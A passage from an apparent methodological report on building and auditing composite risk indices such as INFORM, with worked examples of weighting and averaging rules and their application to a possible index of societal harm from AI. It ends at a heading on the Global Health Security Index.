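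The alternatives to equal weights all have drawbacks. Statisticians can derive weights from the correlations between indicators, but a correlation does not show how much an indicator matters. Experts can divide 100 points among the indicators, although the OECD finds that this becomes too taxing with more than about ten or twelve indicators. They can also compare indicators two at a time. The OECD tried several methods on the Technology Achievement Index, a UN index with eight indicators, using data for 23 countries. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second when experts compared pairs, because the experts gave more weight to technology exports and science students.

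An indicator with a large weight may have little effect on the ranking if societies barely differ on it. For example, suppose three societies differ greatly in how many of their hospitals lack backup systems but hardly at all in the weakness of their laws on reporting attacks. The hospital indicator may then determine their ranking even if the indicator for laws has a larger weight.

| Society | Weak reporting laws (80% of the weight) | Missing backups (20% of the weight) | Total |
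|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 2 | 4.40 |
| Y | 5.1 | 5 | 5.08 |
| Z | 4.9 | 8 | 5.52 |

The ranking matches the order of the societies' scores for backups, even though backups have only a fifth of the weight. Society Z has the strongest laws of the three but ranks worst. An indicator's influence depends on its weight, how much it varies between societies, and how closely it correlates with the other indicators.

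In real indices, too, a component's influence can differ from its nominal weight, though by less. INFORM's three dimensions each have a third of the weight. De Groeve and colleagues measured their influence by squaring the correlation between each dimension and the total, then converting the results to shares. Hazard and exposure had 28% of the influence, vulnerability 37% and lack of coping capacity 35%. Five natural hazards each had a nominal weight of one fifth, but their shares of influence ranged from 13% for tropical cyclones to 25% for tsunamis. The team was content with the imbalance between the dimensions because disaster-reduction programmes can change vulnerability and coping capacity more easily than hazards.

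For AI the imbalance could be far greater. Companies sell the same models in most countries, so a score for what AI can do might be almost identical everywhere. Even with a third of the weight, it could have almost no influence on the ranking, which would then mostly reflect poverty and the quality of government. A new model that doubled the hazard in every country would leave the ranking unchanged. Anyone checking whether AI was becoming more dangerous would have to compare scores over time, on a scale that could register any increase in the hazard.

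### Three rules for averaging

For three scores *a*, *b* and *c* with equal weights, the two common rules are:

Arithmetic mean = (*a* + *b* + *c*) / 3

Geometric mean = (*a* × *b* × *c*)^(1/3)

With unequal weights that add up to one, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight, and the geometric mean is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight.

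The rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a good score can cancel a bad one. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures of social progress with one that scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the geometric mean is 2.14 for the first and 6 for the second. Raising one of the first country's low scores by a point would increase its geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain would increase the second country's by 4%. When high scores are good, the geometric mean therefore penalises neglect and rewards a government for working on its worst problem.

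In a risk index a high score is bad, which turns this property upside down. The geometric mean still leans towards the lowest score, but that is now the area where the country is safest. INFORM's builders therefore reverse the scores before taking some of their geometric means, and reverse the answer afterwards:

Reversed geometric mean = 10 − [(10 − *a*) × (10 − *b*) × (10 − *c*)]^(1/3)

Two hypothetical societies show how much the result depends on the rule for combining scores. Society A is highly exposed to dangerous AI but has few weaknesses and a strong emergency response. Society B is moderate on all three.

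| | Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Reversed geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 4.33 | 3.30 | 6.0 |
| Society B | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

For A, the reversed scores are 1, 8 and 8. Their product is 64, whose cube root is 4, and 10 − 4 = 6. The two societies are almost level by the arithmetic mean. B is at greater risk by the geometric mean and A by the reversed geometric mean, even though neither society has changed.

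The rules also lead to different advice. The next table shows how far A's total would fall if its government lowered one score by one point.

| Improvement in society A | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Reversed geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard and exposure from 9 to 8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1.04 |
| Vulnerability from 2 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

Under the reversed rule, a government that wanted a better total would work on its exposure, whereas under the plain geometric rule it would work on its vulnerability, even though that is already low.

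Each rule implies a view of how AI does harm. The arithmetic mean fits harms that build up separately, such as losses from fraud and software outages, where a small decrease in one makes up for a small increase in the other. It also assumes that the harms do not make each other worse. The OECD cites laboratory work in which four air pollutants together damaged plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, a propaganda campaign during a hospital outage might damage public trust much more than their separate effects combined.

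The plain geometric mean follows the disaster formula, in which harm requires a hazard, people exposed to it and some weakness. On this view, A's defences protect it well, and a dangerous model is a limited threat to a prepared society. The reversed mean fits the opposite view, that one severe problem is enough to cause harm. For example, an engineered pathogen might overwhelm A despite its good hospitals.

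De Groeve and colleagues suggest using the arithmetic mean when a high total should require both problems, and the reversed geometric mean when either one should be enough. They give the example of Ethiopia, which scored 5.4 for natural hazards and 6.7 for human ones, and Nigeria, which scored 2.4 and 9.6. Both had an arithmetic mean of about 6, but the reversed geometric mean was 6.1 for Ethiopia and 7.3 for Nigeria. Nigeria's higher score makes sense because a country at war is in danger whether or not it has earthquakes.

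INFORM combines hazards using the reversed mean and combines its three dimensions using the plain geometric mean. The same arrangement would be reasonable for most AI misuse. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation are alternative routes to disaster, so a high score on any of them should raise the total, while a society's defences should still be able to lower it. The arrangement would be wrong for an AI system that no defence could contain, which is another reason to assess that danger separately.

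Even after choosing a rule, index builders have to settle details that matter most for extreme scores. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so INFORM rescales its reversed scores to a range from 1 to 10 before multiplying them, then converts the result back. That would lower A's reversed mean from 6.0 to about 5.5. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek recommend a range from 0.1 to 10, because a minimum of 1 makes the most endangered countries harder to tell apart. They found that the change had little effect on INFORM's results. But suppose that A's hazard score rose to the maximum of 10. Its total would be 10 without rescaling, 8.2 with a minimum of 0.1, and 6.6 with INFORM's minimum of 1. In an index built to detect extreme danger from AI, the choice of minimum could determine whether a score was high enough to trigger a warning.

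The plain geometric mean has its own problem with zero, because a zero on any dimension makes the combined score zero. According to INFORM, risk is zero if any of the three dimensions is zero. This holds for the concepts, since people who could not be hurt would be in no danger, but a min-max score of zero means only that a country has reached the good end of the scale, and it may still be at risk.

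### Whether to combine scores at all

A 2006 survey counted more than 160 composite indices comparing countries, and people had been arguing about them for years. The OECD quotes a description of the two camps. Aggregators believe a single figure can capture something real and is the best way to get the attention of journalists and ministers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators and not combine them, because they consider any weights arbitrary.

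The OECD defends composite indices on certain conditions, without claiming to settle the dispute. Builders need a sound theory of what they are measuring. They should also document every step, test how far the results depend on their choices, and publish the index so that readers can break it into its components. If an index meets these conditions, the OECD doesn't consider the lack of objective weights a reason to reject it. It judges an index, like any model, by whether it suits its purpose and whether other experts accept it.

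In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011), who directed the World Bank's research on development, distinguished two kinds of composite. In the first, theory helps set the weights. National income, for example, adds up things as different as haircuts and steel, but economic theory gives a reason to weight them by their prices. In the second, which Ravallion called a mashup index, theory gives little or no guidance, and the builders can include and weight whatever data they can find. An index of societal harm from AI would clearly be a mashup at present. Ravallion suggested that some builders could set their weights by measuring how well each indicator predicts the outcome of interest, but there are almost no outcomes to predict for AI disasters.

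#### Hidden exchange rates

Ravallion's main complaint was that any weighted index implies a rate at which one good thing can replace another, and the builders often haven't worked out what it is. In 2010 the UN Development Programme changed the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean, so that a high score on one component could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. Ravallion calculated that under the new formula an extra year of life expectancy was worth almost $9,000 of income per head in the richest countries but about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, because Zimbabwe's very low income score shrank the effect of everything multiplied by it. Life expectancy there would have had to exceed 150 years for the country's index score to catch up with the next-lowest.

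Members of the index's team replied that it was never meant as a complete measure of welfare or as something for governments to maximise, so its exchange rates were not moral valuations. Ravallion answered that readers need to know the exchange rates built into any index, whatever its makers intend. This seems right, because anyone who uses an index to compare countries accepts its trade-offs, knowingly or not. An AI index that combined deaths from a biological attack, lost jobs and manipulated elections would set exchange rates between them. Its builders should at least calculate and publish those rates.

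A defender of combined scores could say that governments make such trade-offs whenever they set a budget, and that publishing the weights makes the trade-offs visible. This defense holds only if people then debate the weights. Ravallion points out that the Human Development Index weighted its three components equally for 20 years, despite plenty of public discussion.

#### Ranking without trade-offs

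Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo, whose work the OECD draws on, object that people usually set an indicator's weight according to its importance. In an arithmetic or geometric mean, however, the weights help determine how large a gain on one indicator is needed to offset a loss on another. For weights to express importance, the method must not allow such offsetting.

One solution is to compare countries in pairs. For each pair, the analyst adds up the weights of the indicators on which the first country does better, counting half the weight for ties. In the OECD's example, Finland beats the United States on four of eight equally weighted technology indicators, so each gets 0.5. Japan beats South Korea on six of eight and gets 0.75. The analyst then considers every possible ranking and picks the one that agrees best with these pairwise results. The method needs no normalisation, and it can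 handle verbal ratings such as "good" or "medium" alongside numbers.

The voting method has practical drawbacks. Ten countries can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so a global index needs special algorithms. Several rankings can also tie, as three did in the OECD's example with only five countries. The choice of method can also change a country's rank considerably. Among the 23 countries in the technology data, South Korea came fifth by the arithmetic mean, ninth by the voting method and sixteenth by the geometric mean.

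A more serious objection for AI is that the method does not account for the size of differences, which is the information that matters most when the concern is a rare but enormous harm. Society A does better than society B on vulnerability and on coping capacity but worse on the third dimension, hazard and exposure, so it wins by two votes to one and ranks as safer. It would win by the same margin whether its hazard score were 4.4 or 10. Giving hazard more than half the weight would reverse the result, but hazard would then decide every comparison by itself.

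#### False precision and the pursuit of rank

Index builders often defend their weights by showing that other weights produce nearly the same scores, but small differences in scores can still lead to large differences in funding. The World Bank uses ratings of countries' policies and institutions, with extra weight on governance, to divide cheap loans among poor countries. This index has a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted one, but the loan formula magnifies small differences. Ravallion estimated that, out of 77 countries, the extra weight raised the allocations of 16 by at least 20% and lowered those of 15 others by at least 20%.

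One reply is to publish less exact results. Ravallion reports that other researchers have proposed replacing rankings with broad groups of countries that can be reliably distinguished using the data. INFORM partly does this by rounding its scores to one decimal place and presenting countries mainly in five risk classes, and auditors have tested how stable those classes are. But a change of a tenth of a point can still move a country near a boundary into another class.

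Rankings also tempt governments to improve the indicator instead of the thing it stands for. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that the president had ordered quick action on the country's low rank in the World Bank's *Doing Business* index. A few simple changes to the law raised the rank markedly, but the minister admitted that they were unlikely to help the country's development. The index's makers saw such pressure as a benefit, since politicians and journalists easily understand a single ranking. The pressure may help or harm, depending on the indicators. A government could raise its score for AI preparedness by publishing a national strategy, which is easy and may change nothing, but it would have more trouble faking a drill in which hospitals ran for three days without their computers.

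#### What the total adds

Finally, Ravallion asked what anyone would do with the total. Two regions could have the same overall poverty, one because people lack income and the other because they lack schools and clinics. An official who saw only the total might send cash to the region that needs clinics. Similarly, two countries might have equal AI risk scores, one because it has no trained responders and the other because it has no backup systems, and neither would gain much from the other's remedy.

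The OECD replies that readers should look at the index's components separately. Its country profiles show, for example, that Finland led the technology ranking despite a weak result on patents. Ravallion agreed, but then found it unclear why anyone had added the components together.

One reason to combine indicators is that a single total attracts more attention than a table of 70 indicators. Ravallion credited the Human Development Index with reminding people that income isn't everything. Another reason is that a donor with one budget and 191 countries needs some way to decide where to look first. Ravallion did not want to abandon such indices, but he asked for clearer warnings and more modest claims. The case for a total is therefore strongest when it is used for a first look, and weakest when it automatically determines funding or legal duties.

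### Alternatives to a single score

A dashboard presents the indicators side by side without combining them. This keeps trade-offs visible and lets an official match each figure to a remedy. But readers must weigh the indicators themselves, with no way for others to check the weights they use, and people can deflect attention from a bad figure by citing a better one.

A profile with minimum thresholds keeps the dimensions separate and requires each to meet a standard. If the limit were 7, A would fail on hazard and exposure however well it did elsewhere, and B would pass. Ravallion mentions a similar proposal for the Human Development Index, to judge each country by its weakest component. Thresholds suit AI well because excellent schools cannot make up for a society's inability to restore its power grid. Their weakness is that a small difference in score can change the result, since 6.9 passes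 and 7.0 does not. Someone also has to justify the limit, preferably by showing what happens beyond it.

Expected loss replaces scores with real units, as in the example of the river town. Analysts do that calculation for each scenario and add up the results:

Expected loss = Σ (probability of scenario × loss if it happens)

A government can compare an expected loss with the cost of preventing the harm, which it can't do with a score of 4.3. But the probabilities for AI would come largely from expert judgement, so an honest estimate has to be a range, which may cover a factor of a hundred or more. Because an expected loss is an average, it can also be the same for a small chance of catastrophe as for frequent minor harm, so analysts should report the worst plausible losses next to it.

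| Method | Result for society A | Result for society B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 3.3 to 6.0, depending on the rule | 4.3 | Hidden trade-offs |
| Dashboard | 9, 2, 2 | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | No overall judgement |
| Thresholds, with a limit of 7 | Fails on hazard and exposure | Passes | Cliff edge at the limit |
| Pairwise voting | Ranks as safer | Ranks as less safe | Ignores the size of differences |
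| Expected loss | Needs probabilities and losses | Needs probabilities and losses | Wide uncertainty |

These methods can be used together. For AI, a threshold profile is the most defensible starting point, because it doesn't require analysts to weigh deaths against job losses or assign probabilities to events that have never happened. Analysts could add an expected-loss estimate for the few scenarios they understand well enough, such as attacks on hospitals. If donors wanted a single score, analysts could publish it under all three averaging rules. They could then rank a society like B with some confidence, because its score barely changes from one rule to another, but they would need to look more closely at the separate scores for a society like A.

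## What statistical audits of risk indices found

The invented example of Societies A and B shows that changing the averaging rule can reverse a ranking. Statisticians audit an index to find out how much such choices matter for real countries. They recalculate it in many ways, check whether its parts are consistent with each other, and compare it with other indices of the same thing.

### How the auditors tested INFORM

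Lagüera González and Smallenbroek audited INFORM's 2024 edition at the request of its developers. They work at the JRC, which also leads the science behind the index, but they published several unflattering results about their colleagues' work.

The auditors first checked how strongly each indicator correlated with the scores it feeds into. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The auditors wanted correlations between 0.30 and 0.95, because below 0.30 the total barely reflects the indicator, and above 0.95 the two scores are near duplicates and amount to double counting.

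The auditors then used principal component analysis, which tests whether one number can stand for several. We can picture each country as a dot on a chart, with one indicator along each axis. The method finds the line along which the dots are most spread out, called the first principal component. It then finds the line at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. If nearly all the spread lies along the first line, a country's position on that line sums up all the indicators. For two indicators with equal spread and a correlation of size *r*, the share captured by the first line is:

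Share = (1 + *r*) / 2

The first component captures 100% of the variation in two perfectly correlated indicators but only 50% in two unrelated ones, so combining unrelated indicators into a single number would lose half the information. The auditors wanted the first component to capture at least 65% to 70% of the variation, and no other component to capture more than a typical single indicator would.

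INFORM combines scores at 29 points in its structure, and 23 of them passed the audit. The two drought indicators failed because their correlation was −0.02, so their first principal component captured just 51% of their variation. The seven natural hazards also failed because their first component captured only 30%, and the auditors needed three components to describe them.

Such a failure isn't necessarily a mistake. People group hazards such as coastal floods and earthquakes together because they all have natural causes, even though they can strike different places. Landlocked countries have no coastal floods, and many countries lie far from any fault line.

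### How stable INFORM's scores were

For the last test, the auditors recalculated the index 5,000 times. For each run, they drew new weights at random within 25% of INFORM's own, so a dimension with a weight of one third could get anything from 0.25 to 0.41. They also varied how they filled gaps in the data and which small constant they used to keep zeros out of the geometric mean.

The scores changed little in the simulations. For 182 of the 191 countries, the middle 90% of results spanned no more than one point on the ten-point scale. The nine exceptions included Japan, Lebanon, Syria and Ukraine, whose published score was 5.1 and whose simulated scores ran from 4.7 to 6.0. Seventeen countries landed most often in a different risk class from their published one. China, for example, moved from low to medium risk, and Djibouti from high to medium. No country left the highest class, which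 should reassure donors looking for the countries at greatest risk.

However, the 5,000 versions were similar to one another. All of them used the same indicators and treated the data as free of error. None replaced the geometric mean with an arithmetic one, a change that moved South Korea eleven places in the OECD's technology example. The audit therefore shows that INFORM is stable under small changes to its method, but not how the results would differ if the index had been designed differently from the start.

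### What drove the scores

INFORM gives natural and human hazards equal weight within their dimension, but the two correlated very differently with the final score.

| Category | Correlation with the final INFORM score |
|---|---|
| Human hazards | 0.85 |
| Infrastructure | 0.81 |
| Socio-economic vulnerability | 0.77 |
| Vulnerable groups | 0.69 |
| Institutional | 0.67 |
| Natural hazards | 0.45 |

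Human hazards had a correlation of 0.53 with lack of coping capacity, against 0.15 for natural hazards, so they influenced the total more than natural hazards did, even though the two had equal weight. The correlation was probably higher for human hazards because wars are concentrated in poor countries, whereas earthquakes and cyclones strike rich and poor countries alike.

Single indicators differed even more. The Human Development Index had a correlation of 0.80 with the final INFORM score, compared with 0.07 for the number of people exposed to coastal floods and 0.05 for the share of the population exposed to earthquakes. A country's level of human development predicts its INFORM score better than its natural hazard score does.

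Whether this is a flaw depends on what the index is for. Japan had the highest natural hazard score in the world, 8.3, but an overall score of only 2.3. That is reasonable if the aim is to find crises that would overwhelm a country, because Japan is rich and well prepared for earthquakes. Conflict also drives many of the crises that INFORM's partners respond to. The auditors suggested several changes, such as counting only each country's three worst natural hazards. If the developers believed the imbalance was right, the auditors wanted them to explain it to users.

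The dimensions also overlapped. Vulnerability correlated at 0.77 with lack of coping capacity. Vulnerability's development and deprivation component correlated as closely with the infrastructure category in the coping dimension as with its own category (0.96 in both cases). Exposure to epidemics, which INFORM counts as a natural hazard, correlated at 0.78 with poor infrastructure but only 0.38 with the natural hazard category. All three dimensions therefore partly measure poverty.

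### Other indices as ingredients

INFORM uses four composite indices as indicators: the Human Development Index, the Multidimensional Poverty Index, the Gender Inequality Index and the Corruption Perceptions Index. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek warn against this practice in general. Developers who use somebody else's index have no control over how it is built and may count the same thing twice. For example, INFORM counts maternal mortality both as part of the Gender Inequality Index and as a separate indicator of access to health care.

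The warning matters for AI because an AI risk index could easily reuse existing scores for digital development or AI readiness. If it included one of these alongside its own figure for internet access, it would probably count internet access twice. Its results could also jump when the makers of the existing score revised their method, even if nothing had changed in the countries it covers.

### Whether different indices agree

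Comparing indices designed by separate teams is a harder test. In *Global patterns of disaster and climate risk*, Garschagen, Doshi and colleagues (2021) compared INFORM, the WorldRiskIndex, ND-GAIN and the Climate Risk Index. They converted each index's results to ranks and calculated how closely the ranks matched. The table leaves out the Climate Risk Index because that index has no separate parts.

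| Part of the index | INFORM and WorldRiskIndex | WorldRiskIndex and ND-GAIN | INFORM and ND-GAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Vulnerability | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Lack of coping capacity | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Overall risk | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The indices define exposure differently. INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex cover earthquakes, floods, cyclones and droughts, and INFORM adds epidemics. ND-GAIN uses projected effects of climate change, such as changes in crop yields.

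The indices agree on coping capacity even though they share few indicators for it. Only 3 of the 26 coping indicators appeared in more than one index, compared with 6 of the 28 for exposure. Garschagen and colleagues point out that figures on income, poverty, food and health are correlated, so teams that choose different ones still get similar rankings.

The figure of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because INFORM's score for lack of coping capacity also had a correlation of 0.92 with both the WorldRiskIndex's score for susceptibility and its score for lack of adaptive capacity. Coping capacity, susceptibility and adaptive capacity are supposed to be three different things. The indices agree on which countries are poor and badly served, but their scores barely distinguish one kind of weakness from another.

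The Climate Risk Index, which ranks countries by past deaths and economic losses, had a correlation of at most 0.14 with the overall scores of the other three indices. For example, the Central African Republic ranked high on all three but much lower on past losses, while Germany ranked low on all three but higher on past losses. The other three indices agreed best on vulnerability and capacity, but the Climate Risk Index's correlations with those scores were all below 0.1. Its only sizeable correlation, 0.46, was with INFORM's score for exposure to natural hazards.

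The vulnerability scores could still be right. The losses covered only 20 years, which is too short a period to capture rare disasters, and poor countries often do not report their losses. The Climate Risk Index also combines deaths, which are more common in poor countries, with economic losses, which are larger in rich ones. Even the 0.46 may partly reflect population, because large countries tend to have both more people exposed and more people killed.

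A newer study, *Climate Finance Allocations and Vulnerability* (Beynon, 2025), found even less agreement among five indices that donors might use to allocate money for climate adaptation. They included ND-GAIN, the WorldRiskIndex, a version of INFORM for climate change, and a UN index designed to reflect the needs of small island states. For overall risk, the correlation between the WorldRiskIndex and ND-GAIN was 0.08, down from 0.66 in the earlier study. The WorldRiskIndex's makers had changed its formulas in the meantime, which may explain part of the fall. The vulnerability scores of INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex were again more closely correlated, at 0.82, while most correlations for exposure were close to zero.

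In a summary for the Center for Global Development, Beynon reports that of 140 developing countries, only Somalia and Yemen ranked among the 35 most at risk on every index of overall risk. Only Somalia did so on every measure of exposure. Donors who rely on different indices could therefore fund very different sets of countries.

### Tests of social vulnerability indices

Researchers have also tested indices that rank neighbourhoods within a country by social vulnerability, meaning how much conditions such as poverty, age and disability increase people's risk of harm in a disaster. *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models* (2019) describes three common designs. A deductive index adds up a list of indicators. A hierarchical index first groups its indicators into themes, as INFORM does. An inductive index looks for patterns in the data using factor analysis, a method related to principal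 component analysis. Most social vulnerability indices are inductive.

Tate (2011), in *Indices of Social Vulnerability to Hazards*, rebuilt all three designs with many reasonable combinations of choices and found that their rankings were all highly uncertain. Hierarchical designs were the most robust, and inductive designs, the most common type, were the least. Hierarchical rankings were most sensitive to the weights, while inductive rankings were most sensitive to the choice of indicators and the size of the areas compared.

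*Uncertainty Analysis for a Social Vulnerability Index* (Tate, 2013) tested a hierarchical index of US census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people. The study varied the weights, indicators, scale of analysis, normalisation and assumed errors in the data. The ranks were very uncertain, and in about a third of tracts the index's rank was biased compared with the ranks from alternative versions. Ranks were least precise for the most vulnerable tracts, which the index was meant to identify. Tate's result looks much worse than INFORM's, probably in part because Tate varied more of the choices. Neighbourhood data are also noisier than national data.

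Errors in the data can change an index's rankings even when the method stays the same. In *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index*, Saba and Ash (2026) studied an index from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that combines 16 indicators from a household survey. They used the margin of error published for each survey figure to simulate 10,000 versions of the index for 17,113 tracts in eight southeastern states. Although the average simulated score had a correlation of 0.99 with the official score, about a third of tracts shifted in the rankings.

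Saba and Ash found that the most vulnerable tracts had the most reliable scores, which seems to contradict Tate. But they measured uncertainty as a percentage of each tract's average score, which makes places with low scores look less certain. *Quantifying the Impact of Sampling Error in Composite Index Construction* (2026), which also simulated survey errors, found that the communities most affected by social vulnerability often had the most uncertain data. It also found that choices of method shaped the scores as much as real conditions did.

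Most data on AI incidents have no stated margin of error. An auditor would have to either guess how many incidents go unreported in each country or assume, as INFORM's auditors did, that the data are correct.

### Robustness and validity

An index is robust if reasonable changes to its method barely change the results, and valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A robust index can still be invalid. For example, a ranking of countries by the height of their tallest building would be very robust, because different people would get nearly the same measurements, but it would be useless as a measure of flood risk.

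Audits mostly test robustness. They can expose a ranking that depends on arbitrary choices, an indicator that has no effect, or two dimensions that measure the same thing. These are good reasons to distrust or repair an index. But a stable index may be consistently wrong, so passing an audit is weaker evidence for an index than failing one is against it. The INFORM auditors call statistical coherence a necessary but not sufficient condition for a sound index.

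Redundancy can make an index look more robust. The *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) ranks 185 economies by how vulnerable their shipping links are. Two of its three dimensions have a correlation of 0.964, so shifting weight between them can hardly change the ranking. Its builders ran 1,000 simulations, and every one produced a ranking with a correlation above 0.95 with the original. They present this as a sign that the index is sound, but part of the stability comes from the overlap between the two dimensions.

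An index can be stable and coherent without tracking real harm. *Ranking the wrong places* (2026) gives the clearest recent example, an Italian index whose main socio-economic factor correlated at 0.818 with the index but at only 0.035 with the vulnerability inferred from actual losses.

Agreement between indices doesn't prove that they are valid either, because teams that share an assumption, such as that poverty measures the ability to cope with every hazard, will agree whether or not it is true. Validity can be tested only against outcomes that the teams did not use to build their indices, and few teams do this. Garschagen and colleagues recorded sensitivity analysis, which tests robustness, as the validation method for INFORM and the WorldRiskIndex, and none for the other two indices. In *Improving Climate Risk Metrics for Policy Action*, Bekaert, Fonton and colleagues (2025) describe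 validation against observed impacts as the exception. They recommend that anyone who uses an index to set priorities first require robustness tests and a short note relating the scores to real impacts.

*A comparative analysis of disaster risk, vulnerability and resilience composite indicators* (Beccari, 2016) reviewed 106 methods and found only limited use of robustness tests.

### How an AI index could pass an audit and still fail

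Some builders of AI indices already run these tests. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) includes 47 alternative rankings of countries. Among the versions that used arithmetic averages, about a third of countries moved by five places or fewer, another third by six to ten, and the rest by more. The published ranges come from only 13 of the versions and leave out each country's highest and lowest rank, so they make the index look more stable than the full test does.

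*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) scores how well prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI. Moderate changes to its weights produced rankings that correlated above 0.99 with the original. The paper acknowledges that such checks do not remove the method's limitations. This caution is sensible because nobody has yet observed an outcome that would show which countries were ready.

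An index of societal harm from AI could produce equally good statistics while containing almost no information about AI. For example, an index might have ten equally weighted indicators. Eight describe general development, such as income, schooling and hospital beds, and each pair of these has a correlation of 0.8. The other two measure the share of hospitals that could work without their AI supplier and the number of staff trained to respond to AI incidents. For simplicity, the two AI indicators are uncorrelated with the other eight and with each other, and all ten have the same spread. The results of an audit can then be calculated exactly.

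| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of variation captured by the first principal component | 66% |
| Correlation with the original index if the AI indicators count double | 0.98 |
| Correlation with the original index if the AI indicators are left out | 0.98 |
| Correlation of each development indicator with the total | 0.89 |
| Correlation of each AI indicator with the total | 0.14 |

This index would barely pass the test for a single underlying component, and that component would be development. It would also look very robust, because doubling the weight of the AI indicators would barely change the scores. The problem is clear from the third result, since removing all the AI indicators would leave the ranking nearly the same.

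The only warning in a standard audit would be the figure of 0.14, which is below the auditors' minimum of 0.30. The builders might then drop the two AI indicators, which would improve the statistics but make the index unfit for its purpose. INFORM's auditors suggest giving such indicators more weight instead, or grouping them differently.

With ten equal weights, the two AI indicators have a fifth of the weight but account for only about 4% of the variation in the total. Grouping the indicators would reduce this mismatch. If the builders averaged the eight development indicators into one score and the two AI indicators into another, then weighted the two scores equally, AI would account for about 38% of the variation.

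Builders could also run two simple checks that INFORM's audit does not include: removing all the AI indicators to see whether the ranking changes, and comparing the index with income per head. A strong correlation with income could be valid, since rich countries may well cope better with AI-assisted attacks, as they do with earthquakes. But rich countries may also depend more on AI. An index made mostly of development indicators would rate a rich country as low risk even if its hospitals had stopped keeping paper records and could not run without their AI supplier.

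Indicators of harm from AI need a stricter limit on the age of their data than disaster indicators do. In INFORM's 2024 edition, 83% of the data came from the previous four years, and the auditors considered this recent. But a four-year-old figure for how many hospitals rely on AI would describe an earlier generation of AI systems.

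## How risk indices failed when tested and used

Researchers have tested risk indices against the deaths and damage from natural disasters and a pandemic, with mixed results. Other indices have failed in use because staff altered the data or because money depended on a model with a mistake.

### Fitting an index to recorded deaths

Researchers can estimate an index's weights from past disasters instead of choosing them in advance. Peduzzi, Dao and colleagues (2009) did this for the UN Development Programme's Disaster Risk Index in *Assessing global exposure and vulnerability towards natural hazards*. The least developed countries had 11% of the people exposed to natural hazards but 53% of the deaths, while the most developed had 15% of the people exposed and 1.8% of the deaths. Deaths per person exposed were therefore about 40 times as high in the least developed countries.

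The team studied cyclones, droughts, earthquakes and floods between 1980 and 2000. For each hazard, they estimated how many people in each country lived in the affected areas in an average year. If floods reached 200,000 people in one year, 220,000 in another and nobody in the other 19, the country's exposure would be 420,000 / 21 = 20,000 people a year. They took death counts from EM-DAT, an international disaster database.

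Peduzzi and colleagues then assumed that deaths equal a constant multiplied by exposure and by various social conditions, each raised to some power. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so ordinary linear regression can find the powers that best match the recorded deaths. The team assembled 32 social and environmental variables and used statistical tests to decide which to keep. For floods they kept only income per head:

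ln(deaths per year) = 0.905 × ln(people exposed per year) − 0.697 × ln(income per head) − 4.799

For two countries with the same income, the equation predicts about 87% more deaths in the one with twice as many people exposed. At equal exposure, it predicts 38% fewer deaths in a country that is twice as rich as another, and 80% fewer in one that is ten times as rich. The textbook risk formula implies that deaths rise in proportion to exposure, which would make the coefficient on exposure exactly 1. The estimate from the flood data is 0.905, which is close enough to give the formula some support as a calculation.

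The equation accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of flood deaths across 90 countries. Much of this is unsurprising, because countries with more people on flood plains usually have more flood deaths. The published statistics imply that income accounts for about a third of the variation that exposure leaves unexplained. Poverty clearly matters, but most of the difference between equally exposed countries must come from other factors, including chance.

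The other three hazards gave different equations.

| Hazard | Power of exposure | Other variables kept | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones | 0.62 | Income per head, share of land under crops | 81% |
| Droughts | 1.37 | Income per head, share of arable land | 70% |
| Earthquakes | 1.10 | Urban growth, forest cover | 74% |
| Floods | 0.91 | Income per head | 73% |

These differences are a reason for caution about any index that uses one set of vulnerability indicators for every hazard, as INFORM does. Income was the strongest predictor of drought deaths but dropped out of the earthquake equation, which included forest cover. Peduzzi and colleagues suggest that deforested slopes are more likely to slide in an earthquake. This is plausible, but with 32 variables to choose from, some will fit by chance. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since disasters can themselves make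 countries poor.

The good fit also partly reflects how the team handled the data. They left Honduras and Nicaragua out of the cyclone equation because Hurricane Mitch, in 1998, was far more violent than the other storms. Cuba was also an outlier, with far fewer deaths than its exposure and income would suggest, because it evacuates people before a cyclone arrives. For floods, the team identified the flooded river basins from the locations in EM-DAT, which also supplied the death counts. A country that reported its disasters more thoroughly would therefore have had both more recorded deaths and more measured exposure, which probably makes the equation look better than it is.

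Peduzzi and colleagues also compared their results with deaths from 2001 to 2006, which they had not used to fit the equations. They sorted countries into eight classes of risk, and 71% were within one class of where the new deaths would have put them. Six countries were off by four classes. The model underestimated the deaths in Iran's earthquake of December 2003 and Pakistan's of 2005, although it had placed both countries in the second-highest class. The team concluded that the index can sort countries by risk but should not be used to forecast the number of deaths.

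AI has no comparable record from which to estimate weights. Even if it did, the method would work worst for unprecedented events, which are the main concern with frontier AI.

### The Global Health Security Index meets COVID-19

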